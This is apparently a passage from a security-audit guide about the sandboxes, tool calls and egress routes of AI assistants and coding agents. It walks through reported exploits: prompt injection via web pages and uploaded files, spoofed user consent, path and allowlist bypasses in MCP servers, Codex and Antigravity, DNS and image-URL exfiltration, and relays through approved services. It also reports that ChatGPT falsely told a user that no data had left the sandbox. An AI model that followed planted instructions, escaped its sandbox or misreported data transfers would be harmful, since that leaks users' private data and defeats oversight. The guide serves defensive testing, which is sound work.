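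Switching to a new model adds no pairs, but earlier tests no longer count as evidence for any row that the model itself enforces, because they tested a different model. Evidence for rules enforced in code still holds. However, the new model may try a route that the old one never used, exposing a gap that had caused no trouble. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) quotes the October guidance as telling operators to design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

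Some changes come from outside the team. The operator of an MCP server can add an operation to it, and a new version of the sandbox's software can add a mount. A program would catch many of these changes with little effort if it listed the mounts, variables, reachable addresses and available tools at each release and compared them with the previous list. A person would still have to decide which constraint each new flow needs.

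### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Some risks come from a combination of flows, so no single row shows them. An outsider can use an assistant to steal data if the same session has access to private data, reads content that the outsider can write, and can send data somewhere the outsider can receive it. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Two tools can together expose private data to outsiders even though neither is dangerous alone. A tool that searches a company's documents handles private data but has no contact with outsiders. A tool that fetches web pages brings in outsiders' text and can send data out in the addresses it requests, but it has no access to private data. A team reviewing each tool separately could reasonably approve both. If the model uses both in the same session, text on a web page could influence what it looks up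 in the documents and which address it requests next.

To find such combinations, the auditor can mark which rows read private data, which bring in outsiders' text, and which send something out. Any session with all three marks needs a closer look. In the document assistant, the mail connector has all three by itself, because it reads private messages, receives mail from strangers and sends mail. The arrows also show a worse path, which only rules enforced by the model could block. A stranger's message reaches the model, the model names a document and a recipient, and the connector fetches the document and sends it.

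The three parts can enter a session at different times. Because the file store mounts all past uploads, a hostile document uploaded last month can supply the untrusted content in a session where the user opened only their own files. The marks therefore have to cover every store the session inherits, as well as the tools the user has switched on.

Many useful assistants have all three parts by design, so the marks show where a constraint in code matters most but don't prove a vulnerability. The combination also describes only theft by an outsider. An outsider who wants to damage files needs only untrusted content and permission to write, not a way to send data out. In the merged document that Wu and colleagues described, the user leaked a confidential file with no outsider involved.

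### What the current guidance asks

An auditor can use published lists of questions to find what the inventory has missed, but not to replace it. The best known is *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), from OWASP, a non-profit project on software security. Its ten risks include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges, poisoned memory and misleading explanations that win a person's approval. The list connects most of the risks to a real incident.

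These are kinds of harm, so they work best as a second pass. For each risk, the auditor names the rows that could produce it. If there are none, the inventory may be missing a flow. The document assistant has no memory feature, for example, but its file store can have the same effect as poisoned memory because it brings old documents into new sessions. None of the ten headings covers the exposure of one session's files to another, so an auditor who used only the headings could overlook the leftover file in ChatGPT. A separate OWASP (2025) reference, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, is organised around threat models and is closer in method to an inventory.

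NIST's 2026 work covers more of the columns, though much of it is unfinished. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asks how technical measures could constrain an agent's access to its environment. It also asks about the agent's interactions with outsiders, web services, login systems and other agents, and this list is useful for naming components. The request concentrates on risks that come from the model, leaving aside those that agents share with ordinary software, and it excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously. Both limits could exclude a file that persists after its chat ends.

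Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and most other respondents it reviewed wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. NIST plans to do this through overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. NIST's page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* includes single agents and groups of agents among its proposed use cases. As of 20 October 2026, the only draft text on that page was an outline for predictive AI, so auditors had no agent overlay to follow.

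NIST has gone furthest on authority. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed a project to apply identity standards to agents, and NIST followed it with ten design tenets on 27 October. As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), the tenets are that each agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for, its access should be minimal and temporary, and its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try. These tenets would rule out the all-powerful service account used by the document assistant's connector. NIST acknowledges that current standards cannot meet every tenet. The project also includes tracking where prompts and data came from, which can help establish who chose a value, but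 it excludes external agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

The October guidance from the three agencies is stronger on the sandbox itself. It recommends that operators define each agent's intended boundaries, limit network access to an allowlist, and use infrastructure only once where possible, which would also remove leftover files. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as something the agent did uninstructed, and it counts an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so an inventory based on that definition would leave out the stranger's email. TechRadar's contributor adds that the guidance lists the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor but omits access grants and API tokens, the credentials a deployed agent uses to act.

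Tools connected through MCP have their own security guidance. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* is for developers who implement the protocol's authorisation, server operators, and people who evaluate such systems. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) is broader and includes threat modelling, the supply chain of servers and tools, and identity. Both would help with the mail connector if the team had built it on MCP. The folder mounted in the sandbox and the images on the user's screen don't use the protocol, so neither document covers them.

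## Checking the values passed between the model and its tools

The mail connector in the document assistant opened whatever file the model named without checking whether the user was allowed to read it. The model supplies only a piece of text, which the operating system turns into a particular customer's file. A permission check has to examine that file rather than the text, because the user's permission depends on which file is opened.

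The same applies to every argument in a tool call. The harness should treat each one as untrusted input and check what it resolves to. Checking only the form, for example that the file name is a string, catches malformed calls but not a path to another customer's document, which is also a valid string. For the attachment, the harness would find the file, look up its owner and compare that with the person using the session. It has to take that person's identity from the login, because if the tool call had its own field for a user ID, the model could fill in the wrong one.

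The arguments a model passes to a tool are untrusted because the model may have copied them from a stranger's text or got them wrong. Some early toolkits did not account for this. In *LLM4Shell*, Liu, Li and colleagues examined eight frameworks for building applications on language models and found 15 vulnerabilities, most of which let text from the model run as code on the application's own machine. One component of the LangChain toolkit ran whatever code the model wrote without checking it. They then tested 51 applications they had picked out as possibly affected and found 17 vulnerable. Because of that selection, this is not a rate for applications in general. They considered filters in the prompt inadequate, since an attacker who can influence the prompt can influence the model's output.

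### File paths

Suppose the harness should let the model read files only in the folder /data/alice. The simplest test is whether the requested path begins with those characters. It gives the same answer for all four of these paths:

| Path the model writes | Begins with "/data/alice"? | Where the file really is | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| /data/alice/sales.csv | Yes | /data/alice | Allow |
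| /data/alice_old/sales.csv | Yes | /data/alice_old, a neighbouring folder | Refuse |
| /data/alice/../bob/sales.csv | Yes | /data/bob, because two dots mean "the folder above" | Refuse |
| /data/alice/shared/sales.csv | Yes | /data/bob, because "shared" is a symbolic link to it | Refuse |

A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to another location. The operating system follows it automatically, so a program that opens the fourth path gets Bob's file with no sign that a link was involved.

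A correct check can also go out of date, because another program can replace the file with a link to somewhere else after the harness checks the path and before it opens the file. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It matters for assistants because code from the model may still be running in the background, as Park observed in ChatGPT's container, and may be able to write to the folder the harness is reading.

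A safe check therefore follows a fixed order:

1. *Resolve the path.* The harness turns it into a full path, removes the dots and follows every link until it has the real location. It does the same for the allowed folder, which may itself sit behind a link.
2. *Compare by path component.* The harness splits both paths at the slashes and requires the resolved path to start with every name in the allowed folder's path. "alice_old" is a different name from "alice", so the neighbouring folder fails.
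3. *Open by handle.* A handle is the reference that the operating system returns when a program opens a file. It stays attached to that file even if someone later changes what the path leads to. The harness opens the file in a way that refuses links, then reads or writes through the handle without looking up the path again.

The third step needs care because the usual option for refusing links applies only to the last name in the path, so someone could still replace a folder higher up with a link. The Linux system call openat2 can start from a handle on the allowed folder and refuse any path that leads out of it, so the operating system checks and opens the path in a single call.

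The documentation for all2md, which has an MCP module, describes some of these precautions. One function resolves the allowed folders and rejects any that don't exist. On Windows, resolving them also removes differences in letter case, since "Alice" and "alice" are normally the same folder. Another opens a checked path for writing, using operating-system flags that guard against a link swapped in after the check.

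A file that doesn't exist yet has no real location to resolve, so the harness has to resolve the folder that will contain it and create the file inside the resolved folder. A mistake in handling this case caused one of two flaws in the filesystem server for MCP, a reference program that Anthropic maintained for giving models access to chosen folders. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a patch on 1 July.

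The first flaw, listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2025-53110, was the prefix mistake. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the server could give access to unintended files if the start of their path matched an allowed folder. In *EscapeRoute*, Beber traced this to a "starts with" test and used it to list, read and write files in a neighbouring folder.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes the second flaw as access to unintended files through symbolic links inside allowed folders. The server resolved links and correctly raised an error when one led outside these folders. But the code that handled this error also handled errors for files that didn't exist, and it was meant for new files. It therefore checked only the folder containing the link, which was allowed, and then approved the original path. An attacker with such a link in an allowed folder could read or change any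 file that the server's account could reach. Beber showed that this could lead to running code.

Both were weak constraints, since the rule "only these folders" would have stopped the harm if the server had applied it correctly. An auditor who read the configuration would have seen a sensible allowlist. Two harmless tests would have exposed the mistakes, one using a neighbouring folder whose name starts with an allowed folder's name and the other using a link from an allowed folder to a test file outside it.

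In one of Beber's tests, Claude remarked that it had accessed a folder that wasn't on the server's list and that this might be a security vulnerability. A model can notice this kind of problem, but the server had already granted access, so Claude's comment could not act as a constraint.

The public records differ slightly on which versions are safe. GitLab lists the affected versions as those up to 0.6.2 and those from 2025.1.14 to before 2025.7.1, which makes 0.6.3 the first fixed release in the older numbering. The US National Vulnerability Database entries *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* list 0.6.4 instead. Both sources list 2025.7.1 as fixed, so anyone still using 0.6.3 should move to that version or a later one.

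The security company Miggo analysed the patch and found that it replaced the prefix test with a proper containment check and addressed a gap between checking a path and using it. In September, Openwall (2026) published a report of a similar escape, through symbolic links, in another file server for agents. The escape required a link inside a folder the server could reach, such as one an attacker had placed in a synced directory. The report's author checked other servers and concluded that the fault was not systemic. The reference server and two others checked the real path of each entry they reached while traversing subfolders. An auditor should therefore test searches and folder listings separately from single-file reads, since a check on the starting folder doesn't cover the links below it.

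A path check can miss a hard link, whatever order its steps run in. A hard link gives one file two equally valid names, so a file in Bob's folder can also have a genuine path inside Alice's, and resolving that path reveals nothing wrong. The program that opens files is safer running under an account that cannot read Bob's folder, or in a sandbox that doesn't contain it, because a mistake in the path check then does much less damage.

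### The working directory

These checks all compare a path with an allowed folder, so they are useful only if the model cannot choose that folder. The model could choose it in OpenAI's Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex.

Every command starts in a folder called its working directory. A coding agent may need to choose this folder, because some projects' tests run only from a particular subfolder. Codex had a sandbox that limited where commands could write. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* explains that, in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, Codex could treat the working directory chosen by the model as the folder where writing was permitted, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. Commands could then write files and run wherever the Codex process had permission. The sandbox still blocked network access.

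This is the clearest case of a model setting the limit meant to constrain it. The sandbox could enforce that limit without error and still fail to protect the user's other files. Better path checking would not have helped either. Even if the harness resolved the path and compared it component by component, the path would pass, because the harness would be comparing it with a folder the model had picked.

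Tzanko Matev of Codetracer reported the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), which reproduces OpenAI's advisory, lists the same affected versions as NVD. OpenAI fixed the flaw in Codex 0.39.0 and in version 0.4.12 of its code editor extension. Codex now bases the writable folder on where the user started the session.

Bolin, who wrote the account of the Codex agent loop, also made the repair. His note on the change in *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/linux-sandbox* (2025) explains that two functions, one for macOS and one for Linux, each used a single folder for both the command and the sandbox's policy. Miggo describes how the functions now receive a separate folder for each. Bolin also added an automatic test that the two remain distinct. The test is useful because the original code looks reasonable to anyone who reads one function at a time, and a later developer might merge the two values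 again to simplify it.

An auditor can look for the same mistake in any assistant by listing the settings that define its limits and tracing each one to its source. These settings include which folders are writable, whether network access is on, which account runs the code, and which actions need approval. Each should come from the user or the operator. Codex's settings of this kind include extra writable folders and who reviews approvals, according to OpenAI's documentation. When a task requires wider access, the harness should pass the model's request to the user and leave the limit unchanged until the user agrees.

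To test the working directory, the auditor has the harness run a command from a folder outside the session's own. The command tries to create an empty file there. The harness may let the command start in that folder, but the write should fail.

### Commands and their options

A coding agent runs many harmless commands, and few users want to approve each one. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give Codex full access. An allowlist of commands that can run without approval is a natural compromise, but it often identifies a command by name, and the name does not determine what the command will do.

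Codex had such a list, switched on by default, and any command on it skipped both the user's approval and the sandbox. The list included five subcommands of Git, the program that records versions of a project's files. One of them, "git show", normally displays a past change, but Fogel (2026) pointed out in *GitPwned* that it also has options that write chosen text to a file. The harness recognised the words "git" and "show" and ignored what followed them. Fogel, a researcher at Pillar, used the options to alter the project's Git settings so that the next routine Git command ran a program of Fogel's choice with the user's full privileges.

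This was a missing constraint because no rule covered the options. Applying the list perfectly would not have helped, since "git show" was on it. Other protections could not catch the mistake because the list overrode them all. By contrast, Codex had to ask the user when it tried to use a command for fetching web pages in the same demonstration.

Fogel reported the flaw on 7 January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 on 4 February. Bugcrowd, the company that screened the report, could not reproduce the flaw at first because the model refused to follow the planted instruction. Fogel answered that refusal is a matter of chance, and that a model might refuse nine times and comply on the tenth. If the harness would carry out the harmful call whenever the model wrote it, the constraint is missing, and the model's refusals only make an attack less likely to succeed.

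Fogel suggests several remedies, each with a drawback. A harness can refuse the dangerous options, but a developer would have to examine all of Git's many options to find them. It can remove Git from the list of automatically approved commands, but the user would then have to answer more questions. Or it can override the setting that Fogel exploited whenever it runs Git, which blocks one attack but still allows the unwanted write. A list of *permitted* options is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the harness then asks the user about any option nobody has considered instead of silently approving it.

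Even when a policy matches the whole command exactly, the command doesn't always have the same effect. After Fogel changed the settings, an ordinary Git command with no unusual options did something new. Cohen and colleagues, also at Pillar, therefore argue that a policy should consider the folder, the configuration and the possible side effects as well as the arguments. Checking all of that with a list of allowed commands is difficult. It may be easier to separate two privileges that Codex had combined, running without asking for approval and running outside the sandbox. A command that only needs to read could run without approval in a sandbox where every file is read-only. Any attempt to write would then fail, whichever option had caused it.

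Users can recreate the problem through the rules they write. OpenAI lets them write rules that allow, forbid or require approval for commands outside the sandbox. These rules match a command by its prefix, meaning its opening words. A short prefix leaves the rest of the command open, so a user who allows one should consider which options could follow it.

The same confusion can arise in a tool that does not appear to run commands. Antigravity, Google's coding environment for AI agents, has a built-in tool that finds files by name. The model supplies a search pattern, which the tool passes to a program called fd. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, found that fd treated a pattern beginning with a hyphen as an option. One of fd's options runs a program on the files it finds, so the model's search pattern could cause fd to run a program.

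The tool accepted any text as a pattern, including text that no file search would need. It also omitted the marker, usually two hyphens, that tells a program to treat everything after it as data. Developers often try to prevent injected commands by passing each value as a separate argument instead of pasting it into a line of text. This is good practice, but it would not have been enough here, because programs also look for options in separate arguments.

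Antigravity's strictest setting, Secure Mode, limits network access, prevents writes outside the project and runs commands in a sandbox. Secure Mode didn't protect against this flaw because the harness classed the file search as a built-in tool and ran it before applying those restrictions. Lisichkin confirmed the flaw with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off. By Lisichkin's account, Google received the report on 7 January 2026, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and later paid a reward. The Hacker News (2026) also reported the patch but relied on Pillar's analysis for the technical details.

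In an audit, the programs a tool starts matter more than its label. The inventory should record every tool that passes a value from the model to another program, and the auditor should confirm that this program runs under the same restrictions as an ordinary command. Checking tool calls is not enough, however, because in most of Pillar's other cases the agent wrote a file that a program outside the sandbox later trusted.

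### Tool results and the user's approval

After a tool runs, its result goes into the model's prompt as text. The harness can check some results strictly. If a currency service should return a number, the harness can reject anything else, and an attacker can't hide a written instruction in a number. The harness can also limit an order's status to a few known words. It can't restrict a web page or an email this way, because the user wants the model to read the text.

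The model can also use tool results as arguments in later calls. A search may return a file name that a stranger chose, and the model may copy that name into its next request. The harness has to check the name in that request like any other argument, even though it came from one of the harness's own tools.

Since nobody can reliably filter instructions out of ordinary text, many assistants ask the user before acting on instructions they find there. Wu and colleagues tested this safeguard in ChatGPT. They had it open a web page through WebPilot, a plugin that read websites. The page contained an instruction to put a summary of the chat history in a document, which required a second plugin called Doc Maker. ChatGPT asked the user whether to go ahead. When the user typed the same request into the chat, ChatGPT carried it out without asking, so the system distinguished in some way between requests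 from the user and requests from a web page.

Wu and colleagues then added to the page a statement that gave consent and said no further confirmation was needed. ChatGPT produced the document without asking the user.

The model both asked for the user's approval and judged whether the user had given it. A "yes" from the user and a "yes" from a web page both reach the model as text in the same prompt. The experiment dates from early 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would mistake a web page's text for the user's approval. But any assistant that accepts approval as part of the conversation the model reads has the same design weakness.

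Approval must therefore arrive by a channel that only the user controls. In practice this places four requirements on the software around the model:

1. The harness decides which calls need approval, based on the operation and what its arguments resolve to. If the model decides, text in its prompt can persuade it not to ask.
2. The frontend shows the call itself, with the real recipient, file or command. A summary written by the model could leave out the part that matters.
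3. The user answers with a control such as a button, and the signal goes to the harness without passing through the model.
4. The approval covers that call only. If the recipient or the file changes afterwards, the harness asks again.

The outgoing mail in the document assistant meets none of these, because only the model's standing instructions require the user to approve a message. An auditor can establish this without trying to deceive the model, by starting at the mail connector and tracing back through the code to find what makes it send. If text from the model is enough to send a message, then only the model enforces the approval, even if it always asks the user during testing.

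An approval button doesn't protect the user if something else can press it. An assistant that operates the user's browser might be able to click on its own approval window, and code in the sandbox might be able to reach the address where the harness receives the user's answer. Some products also let software answer for the user, such as Codex, which has a setting that replaces manual approval with an automatic review. This may be a sensible way to reduce interruptions, but an auditor should record it as a different constraint because no user has agreed to the action.

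A user can genuinely approve a call that is unsafe. In Anthropic's internal exercise, an employee pasted a hostile prompt into Claude Code in good faith, and might also have clicked "approve". People who answer dozens of approval requests a day are also likely to read them less carefully. It is therefore best to require approval only for a few serious actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, and to rely on the path, folder and command checks for the rest. A harness that tracked where each value came from could ask even less often, only when an outsider's text had influenced the call.

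## Checking what can leave the sandbox

A harness can check every path and option in a command and still miss what the program does once it runs. Code that totals a spreadsheet might also send it out of the sandbox. An auditor therefore has to check egress (every route by which data can leave the sandbox) separately from the tool calls that start the code.

Product descriptions often cover this with a phrase such as "no internet access". In practice the phrase tends to be true only of particular protocols, the agreed formats in which computers exchange data. A firewall may stop programs from connecting to outside addresses while the sandbox can still look up names, contact a few approved services and return text to the user's screen. That leaves four routes to check:

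- *Direct connections* from the sandbox to an outside address.
- *Name lookups* through DNS.
- *Permitted services*, which the sandbox may contact and which may store data or pass it on.
- *Content fetched by the user's screen*, such as an image in the model's answer. The user's own computer makes this request, so the sandbox's firewall never handles it.

### Direct connections

The basic test is to have a program in the sandbox try to connect to a server the auditor owns, then read that server's log. The program should try both a domain name and an IP address, because a filter that works on names may treat the two differently. Vercel, a cloud company that offers a sandbox for agents' code, filters mainly by domain name, with IP address rules as a fallback for traffic without TLS, the usual encryption for web connections.

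The test is worth running even when the configuration looks clear. Claude Code's network sandbox sends outbound traffic through a proxy on the user's machine, which should refuse any host the user hasn't approved. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, a setting that should have blocked all outbound traffic instead allowed all of it in an early version. Anthropic released the sandbox generally on 20 October 2025 and fixed this flaw on 26 November. Aonan Guan, a researcher who later found a different flaw in the same sandbox, says that teams using the setting in between had no way to know their sandbox was effectively off. The public vulnerability record named a software library inside Claude Code, which many users wouldn't have recognised, but they could have discovered the problem by attempting one connection.

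In some sandboxes, the network rules also change during a run. Vercel's sandbox has unrestricted internet access by default, and Vercel suggests installing packages with full access, then restricting it before untrusted code runs. The auditor has to test after the restriction takes effect, and should also check whether a connection opened beforehand still works.

### How a name lookup carries data out

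Before a program connects to www.example.com, it sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up addresses for other machines. If the resolver has no saved answer, it finds the name server responsible for example.com and forwards the name to it. Whoever controls example.com can run that name server and log every name it receives.

A program can send data out of a sandbox by putting it in a name that it looks up through DNS. If code in the sandbox looks up "revenue-fell-in-the-north.example.com", the owner of example.com learns about the revenue even if that name doesn't exist. The code contacts only its own resolver, so a firewall that blocks connections to outside servers doesn't stop the lookup. The answers can also carry data into the sandbox.

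Check Point Research found this route open in ChatGPT. OpenAI had blocked ordinary outbound connections from the container that runs code, but the container could still resolve domain names. If a user pasted in a single malicious prompt, thinking it was a productivity tip, data from the rest of the chat could leak. The researchers could send out the user's messages, text from uploaded files, or the model's own summaries and conclusions.

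The researchers also built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. In the demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results containing the patient's name and described some symptoms. The GPT gave an ordinary-looking assessment while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the assessment. When the user then asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location.

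According to Check Point, the model did not treat the lookups as a data transfer because it operated on the assumption that the container could not send data out. ChatGPT normally showed an approval window when a GPT sent data to an outside service through Actions, the feature built for that purpose. The lookups did not go through Actions, so no window appeared. An auditor should therefore give no weight to the model's account of what left the sandbox.

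Because answers could carry data into the container, the researchers could also run commands there from outside. The results went straight to their server without appearing in the chat, where the model's safety checks might have caught them. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its account on 30 March.

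The block on direct connections held throughout, so this was a missing constraint.

### A failed connection that still reached the server

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for customers' AI agents, had a similar gap. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that DNS lookups of public names still worked in Sandbox mode, which Amazon had advertised as complete isolation with no external access.

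The security company's researchers ran a program in Sandbox mode that tried to contact a server they controlled. Inside the sandbox, the connection appeared to fail with an error message, but the server's log showed that the name lookup had arrived. A tester who checked only the error message would have wrongly recorded that the sandbox passed.

Amazon's security team asked for a fuller demonstration, so the researchers built a two-way channel and used it to read files from S3, Amazon's storage service. The sandbox could reach S3 because it ran with a role, a set of permissions the customer assigns. A default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read all the S3 storage in a customer's account and had full access to the account's stored secrets. The role determined how much data could be stolen through the open lookup, so an auditor who finds an egress route should check next what the sandbox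 can read.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. Amazon deployed a fix on 1 November but later withdrew it. In December, it decided to change its documentation instead, saying that DNS access was intended. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and Amazon closed the route on 15 April. Tests of the same mode in December 2025 and May 2026 would give different results, so the auditor should date each result and repeat the test after the provider changes the service.

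### Eighty lookups for ten kilobytes

Some teams leave DNS open and rely on an alarm that sounds when a sandbox makes unusually many lookups. This offers little protection, as a rough calculation shows.

A DNS name can contain at most 253 characters, with no more than 63 between dots. Suppose the attacker's domain, the dots and a sequence number take up 53 of them, leaving 200 for data. DNS treats capital and small letters as equivalent, so a cautious encoding would use only 32 different symbols, each of which represents 5 bits. One lookup then carries:

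200 × 5 ÷ 8 = 125 bytes

Ten kilobytes, or 10,000 bytes, would need:

10,000 ÷ 125 = 80 lookups

Ten kilobytes is roughly 1,700 words of English, and a few busy web pages can produce the 80 lookups needed to send it. BeyondTrust's demonstration put less data in each lookup, up to 60 encoded characters. At 6 bits per character, it would have needed about 220 lookups to send the same amount.

An attacker may need much less than ten kilobytes. A 500-character summary of someone's medical results would fit in four lookups, and many passwords and API keys would fit in one. The code could also spread its lookups over several hours. An alarm sensitive enough to catch four lookups would go off during ordinary work, such as installing packages.

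Long, random-looking names under a single unfamiliar domain are better evidence of a leak than the number of lookups. But by the time an alarm based on them goes off, the data may already have left. A resolver that refuses any name outside an allowlist stops the data, as long as it does so before forwarding the name to another server. A system that resolves every name and then blocks the connection acts too late, as the AgentCore test showed.

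Vercel takes the stricter approach. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that Vercel's firewall filters DNS with the same domain policy it applies to connections. Vercel says the firewall's most restrictive mode denies all outbound access, including DNS.

### An approved server and a stranger's account

Most useful assistants need to contact something outside the sandbox. An allowlist limits which domains they can reach, but an outsider may still be able to receive data through an approved domain.

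Two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison (2026) recorded under the same title on 14 January. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential real-estate files and uploaded a document containing hidden instructions. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork never asked the user for approval.

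Cowork's sandbox blocked almost the whole internet, but it had to allow api.anthropic.com because the product depends on Anthropic's service. That service includes the Files API, which developers use to upload files. The API key in each request determines which account receives the file, and the hidden instructions supplied the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list, and nothing checked whose key the request carried.

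PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration. It then got Claude Opus 4.5, which it describes as more resistant to injection, to make the same kind of upload in a different scenario. A stronger model might have followed the instructions less often, but the upload route would still have been open. PromptArmor says that Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw in Claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

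Anthropic later wrote that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations, because it permits every function the domain offers. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. For each allowlist entry, an auditor should therefore list what the service can do with data it receives. If the service can store data, the auditor should find out who else can read that data, since even an internal service can let one party leave data for another to collect, as ChatGPT's shared package service did.

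An auditor can test for the Cowork case with two test accounts. The auditor sends a harmless file from one account's sandbox to the approved service, using the other account's key. The request should fail. If it succeeds, anyone who can influence the code running in the sandbox can choose who receives the sandbox's files.

Some firewalls can filter requests by more than domain name. Vercel's can also match a request's path, method (whether it fetches or submits something) and headers (labels sent with it). An operator could use such rules to allow only the function a task needs and block uploads. These rules take more work to maintain, and a new function at an allowed path could let data out again.

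### A real key sent to the wrong server

Docker Sandboxes had nearly the opposite fault. The product runs coding agents in small virtual machines and keeps the developer's real API keys outside them. When an agent contacts an approved service, a proxy on the host supplies the authentication.

Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes how a third-party agent kit that a developer had approved could cause the real key to be sent to an attacker. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* explains that the kit could change after approval, and the product could then disclose a key without asking the developer again. The flaw affected 13 service integrations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, from version 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs demonstrated it with a test Anthropic key, but the findings don't establish that anyone used it widely.

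An auditor who searched this sandbox for stored keys would have found none and might have concluded that the keys were safe. Keeping keys outside the sandbox is still sensible, but the proxy then needs a rule about which server may receive which key. The operator or the user should control that rule, for the same reason that Codex should not have let the model choose its writable folder.

To test the rule, the auditor can give the proxy a dummy key, change the kit's destination to a server the auditor owns, and run the agent again. If the rule works, that server shouldn't receive the key.

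### When the filter and the connection disagree

An allowlist also depends on the filter and the connecting program parsing host names the same way. Guan found that in Claude Code, a specially formed name could pass the proxy's filter because it ended in an approved domain, while the operating system stopped reading the name partway through and connected to a different host.

Like the prefix test on file paths, this was a weak constraint. A safer filter rejects any host name with invalid characters, then uses the same cleaned-up name for the check and the connection.

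Guan and Anthropic disagree about the disclosure. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its team had already found the flaw, published the corrected code on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan's report arrived on 3 April, and Anthropic marked it as a duplicate. Guan dates the fix to version 2.1.90 and objects that Anthropic didn't mention the flaw in its release notes or request an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An auditor who relied on the catalogue alone would have missed the flaw. By either account, versions 2.1.90 and later include the fix.

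### Approved servers that pass data on

An allowlist can work as written and still let data escape, because an approved server may contact other servers. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported such a case in Vercel Sandbox on 13 October. Researchers at AIR, an AI security startup, had the sandbox send an approved server a specially made digital certificate, a file that normally proves a computer's or person's identity. While handling the certificate, the approved server sent a request containing the data to a server the researchers controlled.

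In August, Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break its sandbox, and the challenge explicitly included defeating the firewall, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. The firewall checks outbound connections and DNS against the operator's policy. In AIR's scenario, it checked only an approved connection, because the forbidden one started at the other end.

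AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel needed time to patch the flaw and did not yet know how. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so the public description at that date came from AIR. The company had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw but could not rule it out.

GitLab (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested reached the internet through an internal service that their sandbox was allowed to contact.

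The inventory of flows can show where to look for such relays. Each permitted service, including any that the assistant's team doesn't run, needs rows for everything it can contact. Services that fetch web addresses, send notifications, follow redirects or verify certificates deserve particular attention. An operator can restrict an internal service's outbound connections but has little control over a public service's, so the choice may be to remove the public service from the allowlist or to keep private data out of sandboxes that can reach it.

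### Images that the user's browser fetches

Data can also leave after the code in the sandbox has finished running. Suppose the code prints a customer's name and the model includes that name in an image URL in its answer. When the frontend displays the answer, it may request the image automatically. This sends the name to the server in the URL, so the server's owner receives it even if no image exists.

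Wu and colleagues tested this route in ChatGPT with GPT-4. GPT-4 refused direct requests for a link to an outside image, but the researchers could get around the refusal, for example by putting the request on a web page for the model to read. They then had ChatGPT read a page that asked for an image whose address contained a made-up secret. The image did not load, and the link was missing from the source of the chat page.

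The researchers used their browser's developer tools to find out why. Before displaying the image, ChatGPT's web client sent the link to an OpenAI server, which returned true or false. If it returned false, the client did not load the image. The researchers called this constraint the "Safe URL Check".

They bypassed it by making sure the address was already in the conversation before the frontend tried to display it. OpenAI may have reasoned that the model could not have built such an address from private data. But a conversation also contains text that outsiders wrote, including web pages, and text that the model produced earlier in response to it. In their full attack, a user asked ChatGPT to open a malicious website, and the user's chat history reached the attacker's server without the attacker needing to control anything the user typed.

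These results date from early 2024, and ChatGPT may handle image links differently now. In March 2026, Check Point Research reported that ChatGPT's web search did not allow sensitive chat content to leave in specially constructed URLs. That safeguard applies to requests from the search tool, not to images, which the user's browser fetches. An auditor has to test the product itself to find out how it handles image links now, and can start with a single image on their own server.

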